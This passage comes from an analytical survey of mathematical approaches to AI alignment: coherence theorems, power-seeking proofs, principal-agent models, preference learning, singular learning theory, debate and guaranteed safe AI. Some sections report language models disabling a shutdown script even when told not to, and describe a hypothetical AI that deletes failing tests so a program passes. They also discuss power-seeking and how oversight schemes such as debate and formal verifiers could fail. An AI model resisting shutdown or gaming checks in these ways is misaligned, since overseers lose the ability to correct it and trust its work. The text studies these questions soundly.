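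Unlike the traveller between cities, this agent can avoid losing by following the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the perfect egg, it will refuse the scratched one and keep the album. Nobody can pump an agent that follows this rule, and Thornley proves that an agent with transitive strict preferences never has to act against them to follow it, if the agent knows what trades are coming and can think ahead. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has offered a stronger pump, but it assumes that a rational agent ignores options it can no longer have. Thornley sees no reason why an AI should ignore them if remembering them saves it money.

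Many replies concerned the title. In the comments, Shah offered a "fairly boring" coherence theorem: if an agent will pay to move from one world to a second, and from the second to a third, and nobody can money-pump it, then it will not also move from the third back to the first for free. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem but answered that it only rules out going in circles, which is much weaker than requiring the agent to maximize expected utility. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *There are no coherence theorems* complained that one could equally deny that there are impossibility theorems about voting, because nobody has proved their assumptions. This is a fair criticism of the title, but it doesn't refute Thornley's substantive point. People had used the theorems to predict what AI systems would be like, and for that purpose it matters a great deal whether the assumptions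 hold.

The same commenter made a better objection by asking for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. Markets may be one. The alignment researcher John Wentworth had argued that a market of utility-maximizing traders cannot be exploited, even though the market as a whole maximizes no utility function. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he reports a critic's reply that the traders would contract with one another until the market did maximize one.

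A committee of two shows how this could happen. Each member has a veto. One proposal would benefit the first member by 5 and harm the second by 1, and another would do the reverse. Each member vetoes the proposal that would harm him, so the committee adopts neither. If they agree beforehand to accept both, each gains a net 4. To an outsider, the committee then looks like a single agent that adds up the two members' gains. An AI system with gaps in its preferences might close them for similar reasons, if its parts can make such bargains and keep them.

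Thornley's rule also requires foresight. Suppose the agent can swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. An agent that considers one trade at a time may refuse the first swap and miss the dollar. Thornley discusses this problem in a comment on *Why Not Subagents*, because real agents are sometimes short-sighted and such losses would give them a reason to complete their preferences. The strength of that reason depends on how often such trades come up, which can't be determined from a theorem about preferences.

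Bales also concludes that the coherence argument fails, though he thinks seeing where it fails teaches us something about how to model advanced AI. Thornley, for one, learned that violating an axiom might be useful. In later work he proposed that developers train systems to have no preference between being switched off earlier and being switched off later. Such a system would not give anything up to keep itself running, much as the owner of the egg would not pay a dollar to avoid the album. The original argument implies that any system would lose this lack of preference by the time it became advanced.

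By 2025 researchers could look for preferences in actual systems. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to the answers. Larger models chose more consistently. Critics noticed that in several cases the order of the two options affected the answer more than their content did. The researchers had sensibly averaged over both orders to remove this bias, but averaging makes a model that always picks the first option look indifferent, because it then appears to pick each option half the time. To tell indifference from a gap in preferences, researchers need Thornley's extra dollar test, in which they improve one option slightly and check whether the model now reliably chooses it.

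### One outcome or a choice of three

Even if an AI system has goals, it may not want power. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) replaced Omohundro's informal reasoning on this point with theorems. They studied agents that move between states, collect a reward in each and act to collect as much reward as possible.

A toy case contains the main idea. An agent has two possible moves. One leads to a single outcome, say being switched off. The other leads to a room from which it can choose among three further outcomes. Suppose someone draws the four rewards independently from one continuous distribution. Ties then have no chance of occurring, and each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward. The room contains three of the four outcomes, so going to the room is the best move with probability 3/4. With *k* outcomes in the room, the probability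 is

*k*/(*k* + 1).

With 99 outcomes, the agent should avoid the off switch 99 times in 100.

The theorems don't rely on drawing rewards from a particular distribution. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. In 18 of them, the highest reward goes to one of the three outcomes in the room, and in 6 it goes to being switched off. Turner and colleagues proved results of this kind for much larger environments that have enough symmetry. In that sense, most reward functions make it best for the agent to keep its options open.

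The proofs are sound, but "most" refers to most reward functions, and developers do not choose a reward function at random. Suppose the rewards in the toy case are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the developers then add 0.5 to the reward for being switched off. The chance that the room is the better move falls from 75 percent to about 27 percent. Without that bonus, the chance is still only 50 percent if the agent doesn't distinguish between the three outcomes in the room, because they then have the same reward and count as one outcome. Anyone who applies the theorem to a trained system therefore has to argue that training leaves the system's goals about as unrelated to the off switch as a random draw would.

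Turner himself came to doubt the application. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that reward changes a system during training but need not become the system's goal. A program rewarded for winning games may acquire habits that won games in training but may be far from optimal elsewhere. He has since said that optimal policies are a poor guide to what training produces, and has regretted that his earlier paper on them may have misled people about this. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), he and Prasad Tadepalli proved that similar results hold for many agents that do not act optimally, provided that someone can redirect them from one outcome to another by changing some setting. This requirement is weaker than optimality, but one still has to know how training determines the setting.

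In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow assumed for the sake of argument that an AI's goals would be random. He found that a rational agent with such goals would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more options later. The last tendency is close to Turner's result. But Gallow found no general tendency for the agent to acquire resources or improve itself, both of which were on Omohundro's list. He concluded that the tendencies he did find give at best weak support to the prediction that superintelligent machines will cause a catastrophe.

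Christian Tarsney, also a philosopher, reached a more mixed verdict in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He thinks there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that it is often unclear which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. For example, a large army is more powerful than a large library for some purposes but not for others. He thinks the claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of an agent with a good chance of getting nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal.

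In the same year, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish tested several language models for *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave the models simple tasks and told them that a script would shut down the computer before they had finished. Some models disabled the script, and some did so even when explicitly told to let it run. This is evidence that a trained system can resist being switched off, and it deserves more weight than a count of reward functions. It fits Omohundro's original reasoning well, since a model that stops running cannot finish its task, but it does not support the figure of 3/4. The models had a particular task and had been trained to complete tasks, and their behaviour varied a lot from one model to another, which would be surprising if it depended mainly on the number of available outcomes.

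### A manager and a shop

Economists use principal–agent theory to explain what goes wrong when a *principal* hires an *agent* who knows things that the principal does not. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the theory counts against the catastrophic scenarios.

Suppose the owner of a shop hires a manager. A good week is worth $1,000 to the owner and a bad one is worth nothing. If the manager works hard, which he would pay $100 to avoid, the chance of a good week rises from 40 to 80 percent. The owner can't see how hard he works and can't fine him after a bad week, so she offers a bonus *B* for each good one. He will work hard if

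0.8*B* − 100 ≥ 0.4*B*, which means *B* ≥ 250.

On average the owner pays him $200 a week for effort that costs him $100. Economists call the other $100 an *agency rent*. She would rather not pay it, but she still does much better than if he were idle.

Now suppose she finds a more capable manager, whose hard work raises the chance of a good week to 90 percent. A bonus of $200 is enough for him. He earns $180 on average, and his rent falls to $80. The more capable agent is easier to manage in this example. Different numbers could reverse this result, but nothing in the model makes the owner's losses rise dramatically as the agent's ability grows.

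In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Hanson responded to predictions that people would delegate more and more to AI systems until they lost control of them. He argued that these predictions assume an agent becomes ruinous to employ once it is much cleverer than its employer, and he found no support for this in the large economics literature on agency. People already hire lawyers and doctors who know far more than they do, and mostly benefit.

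Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, replied that the literature offers little help with the question. Its models seldom include an agent who is much more capable than the principal, and small changes in assumptions can change their conclusions. They usually assume that someone will enforce the contract. They also assume that the agent works for pay, and it isn't clear what use an AI system would have for pay. Carlier and Davidson added that the agency rent is too narrow a measure of what could go wrong.

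The shop illustrates their point. The manager in the model can only work or be idle. If he could also take the shop, worth $50,000, and no court could make him give it back, a $250 bonus would not deter him. The owner's losses are limited in the model because the modeller left that option out, which is reasonable where courts can make a manager return the shop.

Hanson answered that real employers often fail to foresee what their agents might do. If models that leave out such surprises explained real agency relationships badly, economists would have had strong reason to build better ones. He thought those who expect AI to be different should produce a model that shows how. The request is reasonable, and a model that includes theft is not hard to write. But his appeal to experience is weaker than it looks, because all the relationships economists have studied involve human agents who need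 money, live under laws and cannot copy themselves. The usual models' success with those relationships is no evidence about agents that differ in all these ways. So the theory gives no reason to expect a catastrophe and little reason to rule one out.

### One number for every answer

So far the theory of choice has served to predict what machines will do. Developers also use it to represent what people want. To train a chatbot, they commonly show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then fit a reward *r* to each answer with a formula from the statistics of choice:

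probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

If 80 percent of people prefer A to B, A's reward is 1.39 higher than B's. If 80 percent also prefer B to C, the formula implies that about 94 percent will prefer A to C. The developers then adjust the chatbot to give answers with high rewards.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to this on several grounds in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. One is that a single scale leaves no room for values that people cannot compare. Suppose one answer is kinder and the other is more candid, and people split evenly between them. They may all be indifferent, they may all be unable to weigh kindness against candour, or half may strongly want one answer and half the other. The formula gives the two answers the same reward in every case, so a chatbot trained on the result has no basis for deciding whether to pick either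 answer, ask the user which she wants, or treat different users differently.

They also doubt that rational agents have to maximize expected utility, partly because of arguments like Thornley's. Where the theory does apply, it does not determine which preferences are acceptable, since someone who consistently prefers to defraud her customers satisfies all four axioms.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align an AI system with standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than with preferences. The people the system affects would negotiate those standards. In the case of the firm that asked an AI system to repair a program, a manager who sees only that the program now passes all its tests may prefer the version in which the system deleted the tests it had failed. A competent programmer knows not to do that, whatever the manager prefers, but the manager's choice between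 the two versions does not reflect this knowledge of programming.

Their proposal has a difficulty of its own, because people disagree about standards as well as preferences. A negotiation over what a good assistant should say about abortion or religion may not end in agreement, and someone must still decide how the system behaves in the meantime. Developers also need a way to rank answers during training, and numerical scores are the obvious choice. They could write the programmers' rule into a utility function by giving any deletion of tests a very low score. That would be a legitimate use of the theory, but the useful part would be the rule, which came from the programmers.

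The utility model is easiest to defend where someone has already decided which outcomes matter. For example, an AI system might manage a hospital's purchasing with a fixed budget and a list of treatments whose effects doctors have measured. If its purchases fit no consistent set of values, some other plan would save more patients of one kind and no fewer of any other. Yudkowsky's argument about the administrator applies in full to this system, without speculation about superintelligence. The developers can also go through the purchases and look for a better plan.

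The formality has also been useful in the wider debate, for the reason Haldane gave. The argument about advanced AI rested on stated axioms, so Thornley could point to the one he thought false and others could try to repair the argument.

But the purchasing system works from a list of outcomes that people drew up for it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, the economist Naudé (2023) thinks expected-utility theory can help the designers of AI systems with several problems, including the subgoals that worried Omohundro, but that it confines those systems to "small worlds", in which the possible outcomes are known in advance. A hospital's order book is such a world, but a general-purpose assistant does not work in one, and neither would the self-improving machines for which Omohundro borrowed the theory.

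## Mathematical theories of AI training and safety guarantees

Researchers have applied mathematics from other fields both to training AI systems and to deciding whether to trust them afterwards. In singular learning theory, they use algebraic geometry to try to work out which solutions a neural network will find during training. AI safety via debate comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, and would let people judge work they could not do themselves. Guaranteed safe AI extends the methods engineers use to prove that software meets its requirements. All three programmes have theorems, so most of the dispute concerns the later steps of a transfer, from the mapping to the test.

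### How fast the good settings run out

A neural network turns an input into an output using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce the *loss*, which measures the network's errors on a set of examples. In classical statistics, one can measure a model's complexity by counting its parameters, because each setting of them usually gives a different function. This doesn't work for neural networks, because different settings can give the same function. For example, swapping two neurons along with their connections changes many parameters but not the output. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models of this kind.

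Watanabe measures complexity by how fast the set of near-optimal parameters shrinks as one demands a lower loss. Suppose a model has one parameter *w*, and its best setting is 0. If the loss is *w*², a loss below 0.0001 requires *w* to lie between −0.01 and 0.01, a range of width 0.02. If the loss is *w*⁴, the range runs from −0.1 to 0.1 and has width 0.2. For a loss below *ε*, the widths are

2*ε*^(1/2) and 2*ε*^(1/4).

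The exponents, 1/2 and 1/4, are the *learning coefficients*. The model with loss *w*⁴ counts as simpler because a learner need not set its parameter so precisely. With many parameters the width becomes a volume, and for small *ε*

*V*(*ε*) ≈ *c* × *ε*^*λ* × (−ln *ε*)^(*m* − 1),

where *λ* is the learning coefficient, *c* is a constant, and *m* is a whole number that equals 1 in simple cases. A classical model with *d* parameters has *λ* = *d*/2, but a neural network's coefficient can be much lower.

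*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a local version, which measures complexity around the setting that training has reached. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) mentions a proof that a smooth change of coordinates does not alter this local coefficient. For example, recording *w* in different units changes the widths but not the rate at which they shrink.

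Watanabe's main result concerns an ideal Bayesian learner, which begins by spreading its belief over all settings and then shifts it towards those that fit the examples. The *free energy* *F* of a region of settings is minus the logarithm of the total weight it receives, so the learner favours regions where *F* is low. After *n* examples,

*F* ≈ *nL* + *λ* ln *n*,

where *L* is the loss per example at the region's best setting. (A smaller term involves *m*.) If two regions have the same loss, the one with the lower coefficient gets more weight. After 10,000 examples, the *w*⁴ region would have about 10,000^(1/4), or ten times, the weight of the *w*² region. *Patterning* (2026) describes this as a preference for simpler solutions among those with equal loss.

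The formula also predicts sudden changes. Suppose a rough solution has a coefficient of 10, and a precise one has a coefficient of 50 but a loss 0.01 lower per example. After 10,000 examples, the rough solution's penalty for extra errors is 100 and the precise solution's penalty for extra complexity is 40 × ln 10,000 ≈ 368, so the learner favours the rough one. After 100,000 examples, the penalties are 1,000 and 461, so it favours the precise one. The switch comes at about 43,000 examples. Proponents hope to explain abrupt changes in real training the same way.

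In practice, however, developers train models with gradient descent rather than Bayesian inference. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in a direction that lowers the loss. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) presents the extension of the theory to gradient descent as a proposal, not a theorem.

### A wide valley around the wrong function

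The best-known criticism of singular learning theory concerns what it explains. A network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits will usually recognize new digits too, although one would expect a polynomial with 500,000 coefficients fitted to 50,000 points to predict new points badly. The network could also have learned a useless function, since researchers can train such networks to reproduce random labels. Some expositions of the theory suggested that the network finds a good function because training favours low learning coefficients, which mean simple functions, and simple functions generalize.

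In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse argued that a function with a low learning coefficient need not be simple. His example was a model with 15 parameters that fits polynomials up to *x*⁴. One parameter sets the constant term, a product of two others multiplies *x*, and so on up to a product of five that multiplies *x*⁴. Given one data point that both a constant and *x*⁴ fit, most people would guess the constant. Skalse claimed that *x*⁴ has the lower coefficient, because there are more ways to vary its parameters without changing the function.

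Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, said in the comments on Skalse's post that he wasn't sure of this. His doubt was justified, because with enough data to determine the whole function, each of the five terms contributes 1/2 whether its product is 0 or 1, so both functions have a coefficient of 5/2. But the example is easy to repair. A designer could build a machine in which the loss rises as *w*² around the constant and as *w*⁴ around *x*⁴, and by the calculation above a Bayesian learner would favour *x*⁴ by ten to one. Murfet agreed that such machines are possible. The coefficient measures how precisely a particular machine's parameters must be set to represent a function, and the functions that look simple to people aren't necessarily the ones that need the least precision.

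Murfet then separated two puzzles. One is how any model with more parameters than data can generalize at all, and he thinks the theory comes close to solving it. According to a formula of Watanabe's, the expected error on new examples is roughly

*L*₀ + (*λ* + *ν*)/*n*,

where *L*₀ is roughly the loss at the best setting and *ν* reflects how much the settings that still look plausible disagree in their predictions. If *λ* + *ν* is 500 and there are 50,000 examples, the second term is only 0.01, however many parameters the network has. In a classical model with 500,000 parameters, *λ* + *ν* would be 500,000.

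The other puzzle is why neural networks in particular generalize well on the data people give them. The formula reduces this to the question of why *L*₀, *λ* and *ν* are low for those networks and data, and Murfet said he did not know much about that. Skalse accepted the reduction but prefers another approach. He thinks that randomly chosen network parameters produce simple functions exponentially more often than complicated ones, and that training behaves much like choosing at random among the parameters that fit the training data. If so, this explains generalization without learning coefficients. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that such work could count as part of singular learning theory.

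Another difficulty is that Watanabe's results hold in the limit of unlimited data, where, as Skalse points out, classical theory already explains why models generalize. Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, accepts the theorem but argues that the errors at finite data may be enormous in a model with many parameters. A simple example shows how the limit can be misleading. Suppose the loss is *w*⁴ + 0.0001*w*². The coefficient is 1/2 because the *w*² term dominates near zero, but only when *w* is within 0.01 of zero. With far fewer than a hundred million examples, a learner could hardly distinguish this loss from *w*⁴, and 1/4 would describe its behaviour better.

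### Measuring trained networks

Mathematicians know the exact learning coefficient for only a few kinds of network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) proves an upper bound for another kind and mentions exact results for deep linear networks, which lack the nonlinear steps of ordinary networks. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, calculates the coefficient at certain points of networks built from polynomials. There it equals half the difference between the number of parameters and the number of dimensions of change that the architecture's symmetries allow.

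For ordinary networks, researchers estimate the local learning coefficient by letting the parameters wander at random around the trained setting while the loss pulls them back with strength *k*, and recording how far the loss rises on average. The average rise is 1/(2*k*) when the loss is *w*² and 1/(4*k*) when it is *w*⁴, so multiplying by *k* recovers 1/2 and 1/4. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* reports that such estimates have detected differences in complexity between networks trained in different ways.

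*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* cites half a dozen further papers from 2025 and 2026 as evidence that the approach helps researchers understand networks trained by gradient descent. This is good evidence that the coefficient measures something real, but weaker evidence that gradient descent favours low coefficients as a Bayesian learner would, because a measure can be useful even if the theory it came from describes a different process.

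None of this yet makes an AI system safer. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, argues for the research by comparing AI with steam engines, which people had to understand scientifically before they could prevent disasters. The comparison is a good reason to want a theory of training, but it supports rival theories as well as it supports singular learning theory.

### One step out of a million

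In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, which addresses the judge's problem with an idea from complexity theory. An *interactive proof* lets a verifier with little computing power check a claim by questioning a far more powerful prover it has no reason to trust. Theorists have also studied games in which two provers compete to convince the verifier. Under the proposal, AI systems would be trained in such a game, with two systems as the provers and a person as the verifier.

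Suppose Alice claims that a calculation with about a million steps gives the answer 7, and Bob disagrees. Alice has to state the result she gets halfway through. If her final answer is wrong, she made a mistake in either the first half or the second, and Bob says which. She then states the result halfway through that half, and they repeat the process. After twenty rounds they disagree about a single step, which is the only one the judge has to check. If Bob knows where the mistake is, Alice cannot win with a false answer.

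*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how debate might work for software. One system writes a large change to a program and another looks for flaws. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value, the first system traces through the function, and the critic challenges its account of a library the function calls. In the end, the judge only has to look up which version of the library the firm uses.

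The theorem applies to people if they answer the small questions correctly, real disputes break up into such questions, and an honest debater can find the flaw. Trials with human participants showed a gap between the theorem and real judges. The proof also assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find any flaw.

Real debaters may know that an argument has a flaw without being able to find it. For example, quick tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to recover two huge primes from their product. Suppose Alice claims that such a product is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and asserts that none contains a factor. Bob has run the test and knows that she is wrong, but he does not know which range to challenge. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving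 and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form people could check, but this gives up the saving in work that made debate attractive.

### Paying Bob for his doubts

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' new game, Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the *estimator*, gives probabilities for how the parts will turn out, instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then chooses a part where she thinks his probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she has the direction right and loses if she has it wrong. The debate continues on that part, and in the last round human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

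Suppose Alice has split a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that one part is false and that each is 90 percent likely to be true. If Alice picks a part at random and says 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time. On average she gets

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

So she cannot profit from a flaw that she has hidden from herself as well as from Bob.

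The same defence lets Bob resist some true arguments. Suppose Alice has a correct proof with 100 necessary steps. Bob can say that exactly one step is false and that each is 99 percent likely to be true. Alice knows he is wrong about the conclusion, but she can gain only 0.01 on any one step. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires *stability*. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each part's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε*. For the 100-step proof, *ρ* is 100.

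Arguments from many pieces of evidence do better. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. To remove the majority, Bob has to cast doubt on 50 of the 200, which means giving the 200 studies an average 1/4 chance of being wrong. Alice can pick any of them and gain 0.25, so *ρ* is 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could use computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

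They also assume that Alice can correctly answer every question the debate might reach. They prove that if each assumption fails on no more than *ε*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) of questions, where *d* is the depth of the debate, and training reaches the right equilibrium, Alice will answer more than a fraction 1 − 5*ε* of questions correctly. For example, if *ε* is 0.01, *ρ* is 4 and *d* is 3, Alice will answer more than 95 percent of questions correctly, provided each assumption fails on no more than one question in 25,600.

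If Alice's arguments are unstable, or she cannot answer the questions they raise, Bob can still keep a dishonest Alice from winning on average. The protocol then rejects true arguments as well as false ones, which is safer than accepting false ones. Bob needs only modestly more computing power than Alice when she breaks each claim into few parts, but the bound on how much he needs grows eightfold with every extra part. This is a drawback because the protocol saves the most work when there are many parts and *ρ* is much smaller than their number.

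The proof also shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training would produce him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct him with a procedure that nobody could run, because each step requires the true answers. They report no experiments with the protocol. Earlier experiments, mostly with language models as both debaters and judges, gave what they call "some positive signs". A judge's systematic errors would still distort the game's outcome, because the theorem assumes that human judgement is correct, and they name this as a problem for future work.

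### A tank that cannot overflow

Even with the help of a debate, a human judge checks one answer at a time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) aims for a guarantee that covers a system's behaviour in advance. Its approach has three parts. A *world model* describes how the system's surroundings behave, a *safety specification* sets out what must or must not happen, and a *verifier* produces a proof or other quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification in that model.

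Suppose a controller operates the pump that fills a 100-litre tank. Each minute it reads the water level, and it runs the pump for the next minute only if the tank holds 90 litres or less. In the world model, the pump adds at most 8 litres a minute and nothing else adds water. The specification is that the tank never overflows. If the level is at most 90, a minute later it is at most 98. If it is above 90, the pump is off and the level cannot rise. A tank that starts with no more than 98 litres will therefore never overflow. The proof covers infinitely many possible histories, which testing cannot do.

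The proof is useful only if the world model is accurate and the specification is complete. If the gauge reads 5 litres low, the pump can run when the tank actually holds 95 litres, and the tank will overflow at 103. The specification is also incomplete, because a controller that never runs the pump satisfies it but leaves everyone without water. A better verifier would not find either problem, because neither is an error in the proof.

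Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model needs only enough detail for the specification and the intended use. They say that where possible it should *over-approximate*, meaning that it should allow for more possibilities than will actually occur. For example, an engineer who isn't sure about the gauge can assume it may be wrong by up to 5 litres either way and stop the pump at a reading of 85. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, accepts that trust then depends on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions. She wants tools that help people examine these, and monitors that raise an alarm when observations stop fitting the model.

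This is a good reply for the tank because the engineer knows how gauges fail and can limit the over-approximation accordingly. If she had to assume that the gauge might be wrong by any amount, the only controller she could prove safe would be one that never runs the pump. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what millions of people will do with a chatbot's advice. A model broad enough to include everything they might do would rule out almost any useful answer, while a narrower one could leave out important harms.

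### From gatekeepers to firewalls

The largest attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme backed by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. David Dalrymple designed the programme, which began in 2024, to show that advanced AI could be valuable under mathematical guarantees in settings such as electricity grids. He meant this to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a *gatekeeper*, a system that checks for such guarantees.

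ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million award for machine-learning research shortly before applications were due. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that ordinary models would probably soon have the skills ARIA had intended to pay for. ARIA later called off a planned second round of applications to physical systems. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

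In the new plan of May 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, due to end in 2027, now builds open-source tools that AI systems can use to write formal models and proofs, and applies them first to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new projects that share £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

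Cybersecurity suits the method because people designed the software and the processor it runs on, so a world model can match them closely. In an earlier American military programme, engineers proved the correctness of components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system. Ammann recounts that these components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter. But proving larger systems correct took far too much work, and ARIA hopes that AI will do most of it.

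Proofs would also help the firm whose AI system might delete the tests that its code fails. A small, trusted program can check a proof that the code works for every input, so the AI system cannot pass by removing the inputs on which the code fails. If the AI system also wrote the specification, it could still prove something weaker than the firm wanted, so people who know what the code is for would have to check the specification.

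Some ARIA-funded researchers have taken this need for domain knowledge seriously. ARIA describes a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains that interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how those chains work. The team may still leave out something important, though it has consulted the people most likely to notice an omission.

### A slogan, a theorem and a budget

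All three programmes met evidence against their original claims. In singular learning theory, the retreat was a more modest statement of what the theory offers. Murfet told Skalse that he had met people at a Berkeley workshop and elsewhere who thought the theory had explained why neural networks generalize. He said it was fair to criticize how proponents had presented the theory, and that its present value lay in understanding sudden changes in training and the structures that emerge. A summary on the website of FAR.AI, which hosted Hoogland's 2025 talk, still begins with the stronger claim that the theory "explains why neural networks generalize".

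The debate theorists changed the mathematics to include the difficulty of finding hidden flaws, and designed a new game to deal with it. The first version of their main theorem was wrong because it defined stability by conditional probabilities, meaning each part's probability given the others. The corrected version uses the probability of each part taken separately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state in a footnote that three of the paper's present authors found and fixed the error. Haldane defended mathematics for exposing errors like this one. But the debate theorists have so far corrected the theorem only by reasoning, and finding out whether real arguments are stable enough will require examining arguments in medicine or software.

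ARIA changed what it funded, which is the most costly of these responses and the hardest to fake. It had hoped that developers might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available, but it now says that hypothesis has been falsified. However, ARIA changed course because of evidence about the speed of AI progress and the politics of AI. That evidence did not show whether anyone could write an adequate world model for a general-purpose AI system, and ARIA set aside its plan to make gatekeepers the norm before anyone had tested this. Most of the new work would guarantee the software that AI systems write, not the behaviour of the systems themselves.

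The narrower claim is at least easier to test. In its 2026 call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA offered funding for building and verifying critical components and for adversarial evaluation, so some teams may be paid to try to break components that others have proved secure. If they succeed and the proofs are still valid, they will have found something the world model or the specification left out.

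## What the dispute implies for theorists entering alignment

Economists who studied missing women entered a subject that already had demographers, census tables and decades of fieldwork, but a theorist who enters AI alignment finds much less. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Edmund Lau's write-up of an October 2025 talk by Geoffrey Irving, puts total investment in the field at a few thousand person-years, most of it in a handful of approaches. Irving, one of the inventors of debate, was then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. He wanted complexity theorists, economists and physicists to join because they might notice something the few people already there had missed.

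Alignment has so few established specialists that newcomers can hardly drive them out. But people who train and test AI models have learned things in a few years that theorists would not have guessed. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Irving recalled a chatbot called Sparrow that he worked on at DeepMind around 2022. It mostly answered factual questions, and his team had trained it fairly well to avoid racist remarks. When they then trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. A theorist who modelled Sparrow as an agent with one set of values would have expected it to avoid racism in its poems too.

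This kind of knowledge goes out of date quickly. Das Gupta could use what she learned in Haryana in the 1970s to answer an economist in 2005, but Irving says that experimental research on "personas", the clusters of related traits that models pick up from human writing, is only one or two years old. A theorist therefore needs to catch up through regular contact with people who train models rather than by reading a textbook. AI companies, however, do not show outsiders everything about how they train them.

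Irving's best argument for theory is that the specialists' evidence comes from models whose work people can still mostly check, and he expects behaviour to change once people can't. A mathematical model can at least describe that situation in advance. He may be right, but then theorists have no data about it either. Oster's critics could check her claim against data on the sex of firstborn children, but there are no comparable data on superintelligent systems, so a theorist's mistake about them could last much longer than hers did.

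Theorists entering alignment can easily justify trying their formal tools there. But they have no better case for displacing the researchers already in the field than economists had in other disciplines, since a field this small can't spare the people who would notice the newcomers' errors.

### Who found the flaw in debate

Coase expected specialists in a subject who learned a new technique to outlast technicians who learned the subject. Research on debate is one of the few lines of alignment work with a long enough history to compare with his forecast.

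Irving and his colleagues took the idea of debate from complexity theory. He then hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI, who tested it on people. Her debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who had not seen them. She kept finding and fixing flaws in the rules until she reached one she couldn't fix. Debaters could make obfuscated arguments, which contain a mistake that neither side can locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later designed their new protocol to handle such arguments.

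Irving says the problem is easy to describe mathematically, yet Barnes found it by experiment. A theorist could have found it by asking what happens when debaters don't have unlimited computing power, just as one could have asked what happens when doctors marry. In both cases someone had to see the assumption fail before theorists worked on it. But Barnes's experiments did not produce a repair, and the attempted repair took a good deal of complexity theory.

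Coase's two groups are hard to tell apart in alignment. Irving, for example, has a doctorate in computational physics and has trained models at two AI companies. The work that lasted came from people who knew something about both subjects or worked closely with someone who knew the subject they didn't.

Coase also assumed that specialists would learn any tool worth learning. Irving says that AI companies do hardly any theory because experiments have worked so well for them for so long. He has an interest in saying so, since he co-founded Resolution, a research organization that hires theorists to fill the gap. If he is right, outsiders with mathematical training will keep their advantage longer than Coase would have predicted.

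### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's bet

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, committed to theory long before AI companies took much interest in alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring better morals. He soon rejected that assumption, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on Agent Foundations, a largely mathematical attempt to understand what it is for something to reason and act, including when it is part of the world it reasons about.

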